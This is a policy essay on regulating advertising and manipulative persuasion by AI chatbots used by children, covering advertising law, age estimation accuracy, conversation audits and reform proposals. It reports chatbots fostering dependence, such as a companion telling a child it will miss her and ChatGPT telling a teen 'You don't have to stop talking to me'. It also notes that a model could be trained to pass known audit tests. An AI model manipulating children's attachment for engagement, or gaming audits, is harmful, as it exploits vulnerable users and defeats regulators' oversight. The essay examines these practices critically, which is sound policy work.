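The case for banning a chatbot's self-promotion depends on whether the chatbot itself is harmful. Claypool considers AI companions unsafe for children because they take the place of human relationships. He cites a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. But loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. Claypool acknowledges a Harvard study in which short conversations with a companion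 temporarily relieved adults' loneliness. The evidence doesn't yet justify treating every companion as a harmful product, as we treat cigarettes. If it did, forbidding the fox to mention its subscription wouldn't be enough, because the free version would harm children too.

The family argument applies to a chatbot in two ways. Parents may control the budget better than they did with the Santa Claus telephone lines, because a phone can require a password before each purchase, but they can supervise the persuasion less, because it happens on the child's own screen. In another survey that Claypool cites, two thirds of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI. A chatbot could also help a child pester her parents. A ten-year-old who wants a games console can ask it for the arguments most likely to work on her mother, and get better ones than a commercial would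 give her.

This argument also applies to persuasion that isn't meant to sell anything, such as advice to keep a diet secret. The argument becomes less convincing as children get older, because a sixteen-year-old may have good reasons to disagree with her parents and to keep some things from them.

The argument that childhood should be free of commerce applies to every labelled advertisement, paid recommendation and request to subscribe, however gentle or honest. Taken literally, it also rules out any chatbot that a company offers to children to earn money, since the company is already doing business with them. Most campaigners probably don't intend to go that far. Schools, libraries or public broadcasters would have to provide the chatbots instead, and somebody would have to fund them, as with children's television. The argument does not apply to a free public chatbot that talks a child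 into a political opinion.

### When persuasion serves the child

A tutor that explains why fractions are useful tries to change what a child thinks, and nearly everyone would welcome that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs. But good teaching involves more than argument. For example, Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve learning. The system would be useless if it did not influence what students believe, and a student can sensibly ask for that influence.

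Some methods of persuasion are wrong even when the intentions are good. Klenk imagines a health assistant that checks a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. This may improve his diet. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that on many accounts manipulation does some harm in itself, whatever its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers. Someone could think the teacher was right overall and still wish she had found another way.

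Such persuasion differs from advertising partly in whose interest it serves. An AI maths tutor may use the same words to suggest one more exercise whether the child hasn't yet understood fractions or the company earns more the longer she stays. The difference should appear once she understands fractions, when a tutor that serves her interest will let her stop. A good tutor or health coach tries to make itself less necessary, which can reduce the income of a company that charges by the month. One could check what the system's training rewards. Training that rewards what children remember a month later gives a system less incentive to keep them using it than training that rewards minutes of use.

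It also matters who is accountable for the persuasion. A teacher works under a head teacher, follows a curriculum and may have to explain herself to parents. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a particular relationship. A teacher may press pupils to finish their homework, but not to buy pencils from the teacher's own shop. An AI tutor needs similar terms, and a school or company that is accountable if the tutor breaks them.

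Parents can judge whether a tutor keeps to those terms only if they can see some of what it does, but they need not read every conversation. A father can know that a health coach encourages sleep and exercise, never comments on weight and recommends no products, without reading what his daughter told it about her body. If the child is six, he may reasonably want to see more.

These conditions suggest judging each attempt to persuade separately, instead of approving everything a chatbot does because a school bought it. Some advertising may serve the child who sees it, such as a commercial for bicycle helmets, and an otherwise excellent tutor may recommend its own premium plan.

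### The case against restrictions

Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes banning targeted advertising in chatbots, as a Senate bill called the CHATBOT Act would do. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban all advertising in them. Ambrose's main objection is that advertising pays for many free services, and without it there would be fewer free or cheap ones for children, which would hurt poorer families most. She also thinks critics misunderstand targeting, since companies generally sell the chance to reach a group, such as teenagers who like football, and do not hand over the teenagers' personal details.

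Ambrose would instead require chatbots to disclose paid content, as search engines and influencers already must in the United States, and give parents better controls. Families differ, and a feature that harms one child may help another. She argues that attachment to a character isn't harmful in itself, since imagined relationships can let young people explore who they are safely. Teenagers also ask chatbots about health, sexuality and relationships when they feel they can't ask anyone at home. Restricting content or requiring records for parents could take that privacy away from the teenagers who need it most.

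Some philosophers have defended advertising in general. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that it very rarely manipulates people, and Michael Phillips later collected evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power. People who hold similar views today could point out that no experiment has yet shown a language model persuading a child to buy anything.

Without advertising revenue, companies might stop offering free services, and a poor teenager may have no other tutor. But OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from accounts it identifies as under 18 and still offers them a free service, so at least one large company can pay for children's use in other ways. A small company with mostly young users might not be able to. Kopp reports that about seven in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers in the United States use chatbots, compared with 58% of white teenagers. The teenagers who gain most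 from free services may therefore also see the most persuasion.

Ambrose's point about targeting addresses concerns about privacy but not about exploitation. Kopp describes advertising systems that are given only a goal by a company, such as a sale or a download, and then find the people most likely to respond. Such a system can show an advertisement mainly to teenagers without knowing anyone's age. A girl who has just written that she hates her skin can get an advertisement for a skin cream from a company that never learns her name.

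Her case for disclosure is weaker, because she also argues that most users ignore warning labels and that children don't always understand them. She doesn't explain why a "sponsored" label would work better. She concedes that a companion that acts "sad" when a child doesn't log in is a bad use of the technology. She wants parents to be able to switch such features off, which would help children whose parents know about the chatbot.

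Children have rights of their own, separate from their parents' wishes and companies' interest in revenue. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives them the right to seek and receive information, and to have their views taken seriously in matters that affect them. A fourteen-year-old who uses a chatbot to understand an election or a medical diagnosis would lose something important if a law barred her from using it. She should also have a say in the rules, since she may know better than legislators which messages feel like pressure.

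These rights are a strong reason not to ban children from chatbots or forbid chatbots to discuss controversial subjects with them, but a much weaker reason not to ban paid recommendations. Under such a ban, a child could still ask which trainers last longest and get an answer that no advertiser paid for. The UN committee that monitors the Convention has itself called on governments to prohibit profiling children of any age for commercial purposes.

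## Which rules from advertising law would work on a conversation?

Suppose a ten-year-old girl talks with the cartoon fox every evening. One night it recommends a racing game made by a toy car company, which pays the app for the recommendation. Later it mentions that the paid plan would let it remember her birthday. When she writes that she has to go to bed, it answers that it will miss her. The fox has promoted another company's game and the app's own paid plan. Its goodbye doesn't promote a product, but it may bring her back tomorrow.

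The table shows how the main tools of advertising law would deal with each message if the operator knew that she was ten.

| Tool | Paid recommendation of the game | Paid plan that remembers her birthday | "I'll miss you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for messages that someone pays the app to promote | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Rules for any promotion of a product | Covered | Covered | Probably missed |
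| Separating advertising from other content | Moved out of the fox's replies | Moved out of the fox's replies | Missed |
| Labels | Reveal the payment | Add little | Missed |
| Ban on host selling | Forbidden | Forbidden | Missed |
| Limits on amount or time | Less frequent at best | Less frequent at best | Less frequent at best |
| Ban on directly urging children to buy | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Missed |
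| Limits on data use | Harder to tailor to her | Nothing left to sell | Missed |
| Ban on advertising to children under 13 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably missed |
| Ban on chatbots for children under 13 | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Only keeping her off the app stops all three messages, and it would also stop the fox from helping her with fractions.

### What counts as an advertisement?

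Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a message is an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested how much this definition leaves out on TikTok. In December 2025 they ran three pairs of automated accounts in Germany. One account in each pair gave its age as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21, and both showed the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. Each account watched videos for an hour a day for ten days.

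As the law requires, TikTok did not match paid advertisements to minors' interests, but it did match videos in which influencers and brands promoted products without paying TikTok. This matching was five to eight times as strong as the matching of paid advertisements to adults' interests, and it was strongest for unlabelled promotions.

The audit used only six accounts, and its software misclassified about one video in ten. The matching also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was targeting teenagers, because TikTok may show more beauty videos to someone who likes them, and many beauty videos promote something. Still, a definition based on payment to the platform clearly left out much of the promotion that the minors' accounts received.

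In the fox's case, such a definition covers the game but not the app's own paid plan, while Quebec's wider one covers both. But Quebec's definition depends on what a message is meant to do, which is harder to establish with a chatbot. If the girl asks for a racing game, the fox might recommend the same one in the same words just because it is popular, without anyone paying for the recommendation. An inspector who reads only the conversation can't tell whether the recommendation was paid for.

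### Separation, labels and host selling

After a 2022 workshop on hidden advertising, FTC staff recommended keeping advertising clearly separate from children's entertainment. They also recommended a spoken and on-screen notice at the moment a product appears, and a simple icon that children would learn to recognise.

The app could move the paid plan to a page for parents and put the game on a card below the conversation, but the fox could still spend ten minutes talking enthusiastically about racing before the card appeared.

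Figueroa finds a precedent in an American law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It targets offers that appear just after a customer has paid, look like part of the same checkout, and pass the customer's payment details to another company. The customer reasonably thinks the shopping is over. The girl likewise has no sign that the fox has stopped chatting and started selling, although a recommendation is less serious than an unexpected charge.

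She would at least learn from a label that a company paid for the recommendation. But labels made little difference to adults choosing books, and there is little reason to expect a larger effect on a ten-year-old who adores the fox. Who delivers the notice may also matter. Announcements featuring a programme's own characters hardly helped children recognise commercials, and a notice in the fox's voice might even make the fox seem more honest.

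The ban on host selling fits this case best. It would forbid the fox to promote either product, even if the promotion was truthful and well labelled. Since the fox's programme never ends, the ban would have to apply at all times, as the Swedish rule on television characters does.

A company could try to evade the ban by adding a badger who runs a shop and having the fox send the child there. A rule for chatbots would need to cover every character in the app. It should also let the fox answer a direct question about games, as long as nobody has paid for the answer.

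### Limits on time, pressure and data

American law limits the minutes of commercials in children's programmes, but minutes are a poor measure of advertising in a chat. The fox can recommend the game in one sentence, and can choose an evening when the girl is bored with her old game. A cap of one recommendation a day would prevent constant selling, but the fox could still make that recommendation when it is most likely to persuade her.

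Limits on the length of conversations would reduce her exposure to all three messages. Ambrose objects that children can evade them by opening several accounts, and that families should set their own limits. The mildest version, California's required reminder to take a break every three hours, hardly affects the girl, who may talk to the fox for only 20 minutes a night. A legal cap would have to apply to paying users too, or the company could sell her more time.

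A ban on directly urging children to buy would cover a chatbot saying "Ask your mum to get the plan!" but perhaps not "With the plan, I'd remember your birthday." The second line contains no instruction, but it may work better on a child who sees the chatbot as a friend and doesn't want it to forget. Washington's law fits this case better because it covers spending tied to the relationship.

Limits on data could remove the birthday offer altogether. Under the memory limits in the proposed EU KIDS Act, the company would have no memory to sell her. But the fox would also forget, after each conversation, that she finds fractions difficult.

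It is less clear whether the limits would apply to what she has just typed. Some legal scholars argue that using information people volunteer is not profiling, in which case the EU's ban on profiled advertising to minors would not cover it. Solarova and colleagues disagree, because EU data law defines profiling by what a company does with the data, not by how it got them. On their reading, an app that uses the girl's remarks about cars to predict which game she will want is profiling her. Their reading is more convincing, because otherwise a chatbot could avoid the rule just by asking her what she likes.

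Kopp doubts that limits on data would be enough. A system trained on data from millions of other people can work out from a few messages what is likely to persuade a child, then act on it without keeping a record. Deleting what the company holds about this girl therefore changes little. Kopp would limit what AI systems may do to minors as well as what data they hold. That would cover the goodbye, which needs no data about her, but legislators would have to decide which kinds of influence to forbid.

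### Finding the children

Most of these tools protect the girl only if the law or the company recognises her as a child. An audience test doesn't require checking individual users. If half the fox's users are under 13, a 20% test covers the app and protects all of them. The test works much less well for a general assistant.

If an assistant had 100 million users, 5 million of them under 13 and the rest adults, children would make up 5% of its audience. A 20% threshold would protect none of them. Lowering the threshold to 5% would protect them all, but it would also restrict the advertising shown to the 95 million adults. The FTC staff faced the same problem with television in 1981.

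Everyone watching a television programme saw the same commercial, so it made sense to ask what share of them were children. A private conversation normally has an audience of one, who is either a child or not. To apply an audience test, the company would have to estimate how many of its users are children. A company that can estimate each user's age might as well protect the children individually.

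Suppose the company's age estimator flags 90% of the children but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are invented too.

| Users | Flagged as children | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million children | 4.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 95 million adults | 4.75 million | 90.25 million |

More than half of the flagged users are adults, even though the estimator correctly classifies 95% of adults, because there are 19 adults for every child. For adults to make up only a tenth of those flagged, the estimator could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of all adults.

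The harm from each error depends on what happens to flagged users. If a flag only stops the fox from selling, a wrongly flagged adult loses very little and the company loses some revenue, so it makes sense to flag anyone who might be a child. If a flag locks people out until they show identification, 4.75 million adults have to prove their age or leave. Some have no suitable document, and others will not want to give one to a chatbot company. The fox keeps selling to the half million children whom the estimator misses, possibly for years.

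The company may earn less from each adult it mistakes for a child, so it has a reason to err toward treating children as adults. A regulator should therefore limit how many children the company can mistake for adults, rather than let the company decide.

### How accurate is age estimation?

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced an age-prediction system for ChatGPT's consumer plans. Users the system classifies as minors keep their accounts but get the teen version until they verify that they are adults (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put some adults in the teen version, and that these adults saw proving their age as an invasion of privacy.

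It also misses teenagers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers using adult accounts sent about 1,000 messages suggesting that they were teenagers, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. Eventually they said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

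The testers were presumably adults, and the system considers more than what people write, so it might recognize real teenagers more reliably. That hardly justifies ignoring a user who states her age. But neither the complaints nor the test shows how often the system makes mistakes.

Better measurements exist for software that estimates age from a photograph of a face, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests it regularly. NIST (2026) defines a false positive as someone whom the software takes to be over an age limit they have not reached, so a false positive in these tests is a child whom the software failed to identify as one.

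In the first results, from May 2024, six developers' programs wrongly passed between 5.5% and 23.1% of children under 13, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. That October, a new program from Yoti wrongly passed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12, the third-best result at the time. At that rate, about 415,000 of the 5 million children in the invented example would pass. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* adds that the program's average error for 13- to 16-year-olds was 1.88 years. That is a large error when the law treats 12-year-olds differently from 13-year-olds.

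Age estimation is more reliable with a safety margin. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes another test, in which software has to classify teenagers aged 14 to 17 as under 25. By May 2026 the best program got this wrong for only 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. However, the margin means that most people between 18 and 24 have to prove their age another way.

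Accuracy also varies between groups of people, though the differences are shrinking. In February 2026 the lowest average error for West African women was 2.9 years, compared with 2.5 for West African men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut*.

Results at home may be worse than in these tests. The main photographs come from visa and immigration offices, border crossings and the police, not from children's phones. According to a NIST presentation, the tests also don't cover checks that the camera is seeing a live person, so the figures don't measure how often a ten-year-old could get through by holding up a picture of her older brother.

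### Checking private conversations

Only the girl sees what the fox writes to her, and it may write something different to another child. To enforce any of these rules, a regulator would have to hold its own conversations with the fox or get access to the company's records.

Researchers have already produced such conversations by simulating users, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit of goodbyes. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a 2026 review of AI safety for young people, describes a similar test in which researchers simulated 75 conversations between adolescents in crisis and 25 chatbots. The review reports that companion chatbots gave less appropriate answers than general assistants and were worse at referring users to help.

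A new account may not show how an app treats an established user, so *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had each simulated user chat about family, friends and hobbies before the test began. The study controlled the apps through an automated web browser because most companion apps offer no direct way for other software to use them.

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) describes simulated users of different ages and degrees of vulnerability, whose psychological state changes over the conversations. The researchers assigned each age group a made-up product, such as a companion called Bobo for young children. Simulation allows them to study long relationships without exposing a child to them, but the results don't show what a particular company's app does.

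These methods could test whether the fox sells to children. A regulator could create pairs of accounts, as Solarova and colleagues did, with the same interests but one user aged 10 and the other 30. After several weeks, it could compare how often the fox recommended the game or mentioned the paid plan to each user, and how it reacted when each user left. This would take many conversations, because if the fox recommended the game in 2% of its chats, an inspector would need about 150 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

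Even then, the test would not show whether anyone had paid for the recommendation. To find that out, a regulator needs the company's contracts and the instructions it gives the model. An instruction telling the fox to mention the game whenever a child brings up cars would be strong evidence. Conversation logs would show how often this happened to real users, but they also contain what children confided. An inspector could have the company search the logs for the product's name and hand over only the passages around it, with names removed.

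The model's instructions would not explain a goodbye it learnt in training. An auditor would have to ask what the training rewarded and which figures the company used to choose between versions of the model. If the company kept the version that brought the most children back the next day, that would help explain why the fox says it misses them. No regulator appears to have published such an audit. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots currently lack any independent, verifiable safety testing.

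Requiring audits is not enough if the auditors use the wrong methods. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to have an audit every year. According to Solarova and colleagues, the auditors rely mostly on methods from financial reporting and IT, which suit systems that change little. An auditor who only checks that a company has a policy against manipulating children will not find out what its chatbot writes to them.

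A regulator could instead make the company responsible for the design. The law would ban the fox from pressuring a child who wants to leave, and require the company to test for this before each release and keep the results. JCOTS also recommends regulating design features rather than content. Breaches would be easier to prove, because an inspector could repeat the company's tests. A company might train its model to pass tests that use a known set of goodbyes, so the inspector should also use new ones.

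The Youth AI Safety Institute's work shows why somebody outside the company should repeat the tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and stated that it should not encourage emotional dependence. The institute ran many of the same prompts before and after the launch and found no improvement in conversations about friendship. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Fowler also reports that ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 23% of the replies where reviewers thought one was needed, down from 33% before the launch. It did refuse sexual role-play, and it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult than it had before.

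### Proposals for reform

Figueroa's proposed ban on advertising in a companion's dialogue would stop the fox from recommending the game. He suggests adding the ban to the laws on companion chatbots, but thinks consumer authorities could act without a new law. In Europe they could treat hidden sponsorship as a misleading omission, though a company could answer that charge by disclosing the payment. In the United States the FTC could write a rule against unfair or deceptive practices. Because of the limit Congress imposed in 1980, a rule about advertising to children would probably have to rely on deception rather than unfairness.

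The main difficulty is deciding which chatbots are companions. JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and general assistants is not meaningful for policy, because people also turn to general assistants for companionship. One solution is to apply the ban to every chatbot that talks to minors, but then the company has to know which users are minors. Another is to forbid paid recommendations in any chatbot's replies, whatever the user's age. Adults would lose little, because advertisers could still use labelled cards beside the chat.

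With intent disclosure, the girl might read that the game's maker pays for recommendations and that the company earns more if she comes back. This would cover the goodbye, which an ordinary advertising label does not. But many children her age don't understand persuasive intent, and she may not care about it if she loves the fox. The disclosure would probably be more useful to her parents, for example as a monthly list of the products the fox recommended and how often it tried to keep her talking.

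A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own. The duty could cover all three messages, including ones that no legislator thought to forbid. The company would have to explain how a ten-year-old benefits from being told at bedtime that a fox will miss her. It could still mention the paid plan to her parents if the plan was useful to her.

Ambrose objects that duties of loyalty or care are too vague, so companies would not know how to comply and might remove useful information about mental health or sexuality to avoid being sued. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, would impose a version of such a duty by requiring online services to prevent and reduce harm to minors through their design. Ambrose's objection is strong against a general duty to prevent harm, because people disagree about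 which conversations harm a teenager. It is weaker against a narrow duty not to use a child's attachment to earn money, because that duty would give a company no reason to stop answering questions about depression.

Ambrose would prefer a "child flag". A parent would set it once on the child's phone or tablet, and the device would signal to apps and websites that the user is a minor, without anyone having to scan their face or upload a passport. She suggests it mainly for blocking age-restricted content, but an app could also use it to turn off selling. With the parental controls she also favours, each family could choose whether to allow the fox's affectionate goodbyes.

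The flag protects only children whose parents set it, and many parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. FTC staff wrote of online advertising in general that parents can't keep up with the technology even if they watch most of what their children do. If parents set the flag for half of the 5 million children in the invented example, it would protect 2.5 million, while the age estimator would protect 4.5 million. But the flag would wrongly restrict hardly any adults.

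A company could use both the flag and the estimator. Together they would miss only 250,000 children, if the estimator worked equally well on children with and without a flag. The estimator would still mistake 4.75 million adults for children, which is acceptable if they lose only a cartoon character's sales pitch.
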